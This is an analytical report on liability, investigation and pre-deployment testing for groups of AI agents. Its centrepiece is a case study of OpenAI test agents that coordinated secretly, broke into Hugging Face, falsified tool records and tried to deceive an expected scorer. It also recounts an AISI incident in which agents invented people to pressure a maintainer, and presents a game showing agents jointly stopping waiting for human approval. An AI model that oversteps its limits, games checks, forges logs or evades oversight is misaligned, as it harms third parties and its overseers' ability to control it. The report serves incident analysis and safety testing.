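The difficulty arises when agents belong to different providers. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system", in the singular. Each provider would look for a link to its own system but, with only its own logs, might find none, and then nobody would report the incident. In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the EU's preparation for such cases. The final guidance was still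 missing in July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could help when instances of one model cause harm together in several companies' systems. The EU's code of practice for these developers also recognises risks that arise only from interactions between agents. But Gardhouse points out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the code gives no guidance on reducing such risks and leaves open whether model developers are responsible for them.

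Since 1 January 2026, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The credit score case would not count as a critical safety incident.

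New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Both state laws place the duty on the developer of a model, so many instances of that model acting together could trigger a report. But neither law has a rule for dividing responsibility when models from several developers cause harm together.

### Whether a group of agents should be a legal unit

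Some researchers want the law to treat the group itself as the responsible party. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents with companies, which the law can hold liable as single entities without first working out which employee was at fault. They argue that similar legal and technical structures could work for groups of agents, and suggest that agents operating in markets should carry insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and could keep those without adequate safeguards out of the market.

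Victims would benefit from having one party to sue. In the care example, the resident would not have to show which agent was defective or how much each contributed. The idea also suits harms that arise from the interaction itself, where no single agent can properly be singled out as guilty. It doesn't depend on whether the collective is a group agent with goals of its own, since a legal unit only needs rules about who belongs to it and what it must pay for.

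The main objection to holding the collective itself liable is that this could shield the people behind the agents. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument about legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Suppose several firms put their agents into a collective holding €100,000 and take out the profits every month. If the collective causes €10 million of damage, victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from it, and the firms keep what they earned. Human owners can abuse ordinary companies in the same way, but courts can fine, disqualify or imprison a company's directors. Deleting an agent would do little to deter its owner.

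Where one organisation runs all the agents, a new legal unit would add nothing useful, because victims can already sue the organisation. It would be more useful for lasting groups of agents from several organisations. Even then, the law would have to require enough insurance and a register of which agents belong to the group, and make the agents' owners pay whatever the group can't. It would also have to keep individuals liable for their own misconduct, such as a manager who used the agents to exclude people of a particular ethnicity.

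## A worked case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found one another through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to communicate or to attack another company.

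On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report and METR published a detailed account of its own. METR had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

### From a stray note to an attack

Each ExploitGym agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to extract a "flag", a secret string that proves the agent broke in. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from Artifactory, the internal server they later misused. They shared this server, so one agent could see traces of what others had done there.

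| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file. Others soon find such notes and add their own. |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
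| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings Artifactory down. OpenAI finds that they have administrator control and replaces the server, which clears the board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards on the replacement server. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them to the main board. |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join in. |
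| 12–13 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment. Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. It links its agents to the break-in and says so publicly. |

The agents did not need to break into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR reports that within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks. Instead, they spent days on large joint projects to deceive the scorer they expected.

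In one of those projects, the agents broke into Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. Less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on one of the company's machines, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found digital keys that the earlier agents had left on Artifactory and used them to regain administrator control. Files connected the two groups, so an investigator who looked only for conversations between them could have missed the link.

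### How complete and reliable the record is

METR received a copy of the message board's own record, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. METR pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI gave METR the transcripts in stages, starting with about 285 that it had picked by keyword. When METR's sampling suggested that most of the attack was missing from this set, OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that clearly concerned Hugging Face. It could trace 25% of them to a transcript in the set. Allowing for matches the search missed, the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

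This gap led to a serious misunderstanding. The name "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and METR took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. METR realised only with the fuller set that PHASEONE was an agent, and one of the main coordinators. It also learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

OpenAI selected the later set by a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board's address. This added 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. With this fuller set, METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to an exact action (a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%). Six more came from agents in the set, mostly from periods that their transcripts did not cover. METR could not determine who wrote the last one. It concludes that the set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.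 The sample result of 99 out of 100 is consistent with that, but also with a true figure just under 95%.

The selection rule left out agents that never found the board, so METR could not compare the 1,200 that did with agents that had the same tasks but no contact with others. Those 1,200 were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had started. METR also saw only one transcript from before 7 July and did not study the old server's message board.

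At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool records that agents deliberately falsified. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a harmless command, but the recorded output is a test word that another agent's tool had put there. All the falsified records METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But METR's automated search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably higher. More careful forgeries would also be harder to find.

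METR's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, in which OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but neither report says so. METR's statement is more specific because it includes a count and an example. Until OpenAI explains the difference, an investigator should check important tool results against logs the agents could not reach, such as those on Hugging Face's side.

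METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself a participant, to read transcripts of up to millions of tokens, and this is another source of error. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second opinion, a fresh analyst suggested that the episode was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. Counts that depend on this model's judgment are therefore rough, and their errors may favour the agents.

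### Why it happened

Tasks that the agents could not solve were probably the main trigger. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks higher, at about 30% to 40%. They call a task impossible if the intended weakness cannot yield the flag, though an agent may still get it another way.

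The figure of 47 does not show that impossibility was the only reason. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board. Nearly all the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations, which presumably means agents had no acceptable way to give up.

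Training may also have taught the model to respond as it did. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms rose sharply. Such behaviour sometimes earned a reward. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive score.

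OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training, in which agents work with sub-agents through an official tool. The research model was also in training while the earlier message board existed, so the July agents may have learned during that training that they could use a shared server as a meeting place. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly trends from OpenAI's own review, which METR had no mandate to check. Retraining a model without those episodes would be a much better test.

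The best experimental evidence comes from a test OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first in a bare test set-up and then with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the ChatGPT set-up, which suggests that the bare set-up contributed a great deal to the attacks, whatever the model had learned in training. However, the results of a similar test with OpenAI's coding product are preliminary, and OpenAI does not name the model or say whether it could read messages from other agents.

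The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was probably also a but-for cause of the attack. If they had known that nobody would check how they got their flags, most of them would have had little reason to go to Hugging Face.

It is much harder to find a single agent whose removal would have prevented the attack. An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main message board by asking for help after concluding that its task was impossible. But other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and the agents might well have gathered there if PHASEONE10841 had never posted. Its message can still count as an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition even if it fails the but-for test.

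PHASEONE10841 later passed its notes to a second agent, the coordinator whose name METR had misread, which had the same task and a far larger budget. METR estimates that while the coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Out of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from it, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

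Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes this coordinator as the "one lead agent" in the work on concealment. Most of its assignments concerned ways to deceive the scorer, and it sent orders about Hugging Face only after the attack had begun, so it would be wrong to call it the leader of the attack. The search for credentials began with a request from PHASEONE10841. Agent 38148c found credentials and later discovered a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent, JAN183411, first ran commands there and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

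Even these agents may have been replaceable, since hundreds of others were looking for the same things. The conditions the agents shared are better candidates for but-for causes: they had tasks they could not solve, they could all write to the same server, and no monitor stopped them.

### What the agents knew and wanted

The agents' instructions told them to use only the weakness named in the task. Many wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. METR looked for this kind of awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so it could not reliably estimate how common it was. But it found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

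A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, apparently 38148c, vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. Such cases were rare, but they show that instances could recognise and keep to some limits while ignoring others.

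To find out why agents joined, METR had its AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share | 66 |
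| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| A wish to help its peers | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. An analyst who picked one main motive for each agent judged that about 60% were interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. METR found these two motives hard to tell apart.

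Getting the answers was probably not the agents' main purpose, although OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions and Anderson gives a similar account. The 89 agents in the second row lend that account some support. But the agents kept going when they already had a way to produce every answer, which is a version of the test for intent. This fits METR's view that they wanted to make those answers look legitimate.

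The coordinator's behaviour offers a second, weaker test. It hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. After other agents found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

On this evidence, the agents intended the break-in as a means to a passing score. Nothing in the list of motives suggests that harming Hugging Face was itself a goal. The agents that thought about the harm seem to have accepted it.

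METR also searched all of its transcripts for agents that thought about warning a person. It found between three and six, and none of them warned anyone outside the group of agents. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. The agents had no obvious way to report a problem, which was partly a fault in the test's design, but none of these agents looked for a way.

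The agents' silence does not prove that they were hiding from people. METR found that the agents often planned how to get past the scorer and automated security checks but rarely mentioned human investigators. However, the AI analysts might have missed subtler cases.

### Two readings of the group

Anderson offers two readings, that the group made its members behave worse or that the group was itself an agent, and METR's findings help decide between them.

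There is good evidence that the group influenced its members. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, and some gave their peers' conduct as a reason. But most had found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and Anderson points out that this may have made them easier to influence. The willingness to misuse Hugging Face also predated the attack. In May, when the first notes were just appearing, an OpenAI agent had used a stranger's exposed credential to search the site for a missing file.

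The group's effect on what its members could do is clearer. Once one agent had found a credential or a weakness, hundreds could use it. METR believes that together they reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

Some of the agents' conduct does look like that of an organised body. In one case, a team had agreed that only one member would edit a shared file. When the file vanished and that member stopped responding, a teammate waited, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked it. But the rules did not always work. Another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.

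The agents' willingness to risk their own tasks for the others is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks, because many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen the flag for their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated until others urged it on, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, agent 49903, which still hoped to pass, cancelled a risky experiment shortly before finishing because the danger to its own result outweighed what the others might learn.

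All eleven agents that METR's analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators stopped on or before the morning of 12 July, and the attack soon faded. It is unclear whether their stopping caused this, because the attack had also produced little of use against the scorer by then. On 13 July a different agent organised new work, much of it directed at Artifactory, so the methods of cooperation survived the loss of the coordinators even though the attack had largely ended.

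The first reading explains more with fewer assumptions. Each agent's own task gave it the aim of passing, and the group supplied information, encouragement and a division of labour. METR describes rules for sharing out work, but no procedure by which the group adopted a goal that its members did not already have. Treating the group as a unit is still useful for judging how dangerous it was.

Showing the board's messages to isolated instances would help settle the matter. Outside investigators can't access the internal research model, so they could try this only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts.

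The evidence supports these verdicts on intent:

| Level | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that led the break-in | Probably intended it as a means to a passing score, and accepted the harm to Hugging Face | Fairly high. Their written plans match what they did, but nobody has rerun them. |
| The roughly 700 that took part | Most probably intended to help the break-in succeed. Some took part only briefly. | Moderate. AI analysts assigned the motives, and METR did not check them closely. |
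| The internal research model | Tends to cheat and to break out of its limits when a task seems impossible | Moderate. Many instances did so and training shows the same trend, but there is no comparison group. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some instances joined, but how readily the model does so is undetermined | Low. Few instances took part, and most of what they read came from the other model. |
| The agents together | Probably shared an intention within the main teams, but not necessarily across all 700 | Moderate. They divided work and helped one another, but had similar weights and tasks. |
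| The group as an agent | Not established | Low. The members' own aims explain most of what it did. |

### Who answers for the attack

OpenAI filled nearly every role an investigator has to consider. It trained the models, designed the test environment, gave the agents their tasks and had the power to stop them. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

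In its defence, OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so it is harder to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the exact route. But the company had several warnings of the general danger, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes as missed or ignored. By 6 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents use a message board, reach the internet without permission and take control of a server.

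The responders of 27 June knew about the message board. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered, even after the company had discovered the takeover of Artifactory. It would therefore be unfair to put most of the blame on the on-call staff who let the June run continue. The company had given them no clear rule for agents that communicate without permission, and it is now writing one.

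Stopping that run might not have been enough. In early July, OpenAI paused its tests, closed the weaknesses it knew of and replaced the server, but the agents were posting messages again two days later. The repairs did not address why the agents cheated. A September update to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the break-in to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If OpenAI had seen the June activity that way, it might have asked why the agents were looking for one another before it started thousands more.

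OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week afterwards. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

Other parties played smaller roles. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks and had no control over OpenAI's network. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the first of the flaws on 6 July, too late for JFrog to prevent the earlier takeover. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials in a public dataset, where an agent found 14 of them. That was careless, but those users had no reason to expect hundreds of cooperating agents.

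Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The case that the company should have acted sooner is strong, partly because OpenAI itself concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The legal consequences are less clear. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

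### Disputes over the investigation

METR's investigation was narrow, and OpenAI set many of its limits. The company chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the agents had attacked other targets for other reasons, and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR could talk to OpenAI's researchers and request data, but could not search the company's systems itself.

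OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the others. METR says that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators stand by their main findings, but they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

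Some critics say an investigation on such terms should not be called independent, and that OpenAI got good publicity without full scrutiny. Others argue that METR should have withdrawn, or at least protested loudly, when it became clear that agents had been organising before the period its transcripts covered. Defenders reply that OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied far more data after METR pointed out the gaps. They also think a limited outside account is much better than the company's word alone.

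The critics' case is strongest on questions METR could not examine, such as what happened in May and June and how training shaped the models. It is weaker on the events of 8 to 13 July, for which METR tested how complete its transcripts were and published the result. OpenAI's terms probably limited which questions METR could answer more than they changed its answers.

The use of AI analysts has drawn a separate objection. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the incident tested the hope of using AI to counter a rogue AI, and that this hope "came up short". In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators replied that the team had no strong reason to think its AI analysts would sabotage the work. The investigator believed the team had a fairly good overall picture of how the agents reasoned, but expected such work to become harder. METR adds that people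 could not have read so much material in the time available.

Albergotti's criticism applies better to the investigation than to the attack. The analysts were unreliable, but they helped METR reconstruct what happened. Their mistakes were discovered only where a person checked. During the attack, OpenAI was not monitoring these tests with the kind of AI system that might have caught the agents. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

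If OpenAI agreed, METR could fairly easily reduce the doubt about its analysts by giving the same 100 transcripts to another company's model that took no part in the attack. People could then read the cases where the two models disagree. If 97 agents still appeared to be targeting the scorer, it would be much harder to dismiss that figure as the result of one model's bias in favor of its peers.

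## Testing a group of agents before it is deployed

OpenAI meant to test each of its hacking agents in isolation, and only discovered what they would do together after they had broken into another company. Developers still mostly test models one at a time. Anderson noted in August 2026 that system cards, the safety reports published with new models, contained almost no multi-agent tests. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

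A group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. There is a mathematical proof of this for at least one important property, an agent's willingness to let people stop it.

### Why agents that pass separately can fail together

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explained why an agent might choose to be corrigible. In its model, an agent is unsure whether an action would help or harm a person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. If it waits, the person will approve a useful action and stop a harmful one, so waiting can only improve the result.

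Real people sometimes choose badly, which gives the agent a reason not to wait. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate when that reason wins. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is. The agent prefers to wait if:

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent that is very confident compared with its uncertainty would rather decide for itself.

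In the paper's main example, a firm has two agents that each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the payoff that the first agent expects, then the one that the second expects.

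| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If the other agent switches off, waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. But the first agent does better by acting if the second acts or waits, and if the first acts, the second does better by acting too. Both therefore launch their campaigns without asking, although each would expect a much better result if both waited.

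The agent acts first because waiting would give the manager the extra option of running only the other campaign. The agent expects that option to lose money and knows that the manager sometimes chooses badly. Under the formula, if the second agent acts, the first agent's campaign changes the result by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, while the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

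Corrigibility carries over to the group if the values of the agents' actions add up, because the other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does. But even a small departure from additivity can break corrigibility. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign would expect to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

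The model's two agents choose once, at the same time and without talking, and they calculate expected values in a way that language models don't. The example also starts close to the limit. It therefore can't predict how often real groups will resist being stopped, but it proves that testing each agent separately can't rule out such resistance.

An earlier version of the paper has an example that should worry testers more. Two countries' cyber-defence systems each score 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. In either case, neither system gains by changing its choice alone. The systems could therefore wait in every test and still act in a real crisis, if each came to expect the other to act.

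### The same task in three set-ups

A good test runs the same task with a single agent, with several isolated agents, and with several agents that can communicate. Each set-up should get the same total number of tokens.

The test includes isolated agents because a group has more chances than a single agent to cause harm, even if its members never communicate. If a lone agent does something harmful in 2% of runs, at least one of ten isolated agents will do so in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If ten communicating agents also cause harm in 18% of runs, communication has probably made no difference, whereas a rate of 40% would suggest that it had.

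Testers need to give every set-up they compare the same budget and the same scope. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found almost 13 times as many flaws in total but only about three times as many per token. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

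If the deployed group will have a much larger budget than a single agent, testers should also run the group with that budget. Comparing the two at equal budgets shows what communication adds, but not how much damage the deployed group could do.

The comparison also needs to be fair to the single agent. When Shen and colleagues compared groups with single agents on business proposals, they gave the single agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion. In their software tasks, they allowed it more iterations.

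Testers can then change one feature of the communicating group at a time:

| Feature | What to change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Give every agent the whole task, then give each a narrow job | Whether agents stop raising concerns when their jobs are narrow |
| Shared memory | Keep the shared files between tasks, clear them, or remove them | Whether bad habits spread or persist through the files |
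| One misbehaving member | Replace one agent with one that lies, cheats or breaks down | How far the damage spreads, and whether anyone reports it |

Each run needs a score for the group's outcome and a score for each agent. In the lending example, the group score could be the difference in approval rates between ethnic groups among applicants who would have repaid. Each agent's score would measure whether it followed its instructions and reported any problem it could see. Workers A and B could get perfect scores in a run where the group fails badly. A group can also pass because one agent caught another cheating, and testers should know how close it came to failing.

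### How cheating spreads and what stops it

Vaid has run the largest set of experiments on how bad behaviour spreads among agents. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each one beforehand. The total counts each agent once for every round it worked, and about 16,000 of those counted ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Agents rarely cheated when working alone, so testing them separately would have made the model look fairly safe. In teams, one accepted cheat in the shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, including several attempts to stop the spread.

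| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 2.5% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that the record still showed them code that passed the test.

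Warnings in chat helped a great deal, while a note in the shared record made almost no difference. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a chat warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A test that includes a review step should therefore also check what other agents can still see after a rejection.

Some results are reassuring. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how harmful ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Anderson adds that this may be partly because it is hard for researchers to invent ideas that would spread as well as those that arise naturally.

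Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads once it has started than of how often it would start in a real workplace.

### Groups compared with single agents

Shen and colleagues tested single agents and groups of agents on ten business proposals and two software projects. Each proposal was based on a case in which a US agency had taken action against a company. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. On the proposals, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

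Part of this gap came from refusals, which got perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of its original size. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents 0.72 and the groups 0.38, while the AI grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42. People therefore also rated the groups lower, though by a somewhat smaller margin than the AI grader did (0.34 compared with 0.43).

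The newer Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the proposals, and it also cut the gap from 0.154 to 0.007 on a project to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. But averages can hide rare failures. In two business scenarios, about a car factory and an election, some groups running on Opus 4.5 still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

GPT-4.1 showed no general gap between single agents and groups, but its single agents also scored badly. A tester should therefore report both the scores and the gap.

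How a group is organised may matter less than the model and the task. Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 organisations with different structures and 3 to 16 agents each, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. Anthropic found that assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference when agents built a game together.

Groups can also fail to use information their members have. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option, while other facts, each held by only one agent, favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A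 company that tested only single agents would have expected almost no mistakes.

Anthropic also tested how an agent handles a dishonest source. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Scripting the misbehaving member is a good method because the tester can control exactly how badly it behaves.

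### When separate runs are not separate

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how hard it can be to keep agents isolated. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the agents' full abilities, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

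Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to use accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be independent, but the agents used a public website to share resources between them.

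AISI attributes the misbehavior to the agents' persistence in trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not know how well the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, and it cautions that the conditions were unusual.

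The misbehaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It now plans tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

Testers can also check directly for leaks between runs by putting a different random string in each run's files and searching the other runs' transcripts for that string. If it turns up, the agents have found a channel that the testers missed.

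### Why the run is the unit to count

The AISI incident also shows why counting agents or runs as if they were independent can be misleading. Going by the figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. AISI writes that most of the unauthorised actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some later agents used what earlier ones had left. Because the nine runs were linked, they are weaker evidence of how often the model misbehaves than nine independent runs would be.

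Inside a group, the problem is nearly always present. Agents in the same run read the same messages and react to the same early events, so their behaviour tends to be similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if they all do the same thing. With m agents per run, the results carry about as much information as this number of independent agents:

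total number of agents / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a tester does 10 runs of 50 agents each and ρ is 0.2, the 500 agents provide about as much information as 46 independent agents (500 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 500 / 10.8 ≈ 46).

| Test (ρ = 0.2) | Total agents | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of 50 agents | 500 | 46 |
| 10 runs of 500 agents | 5,000 | 50 |
| 25 runs of 20 agents | 500 | 104 |
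| 100 runs of 50 agents | 5,000 | 463 |

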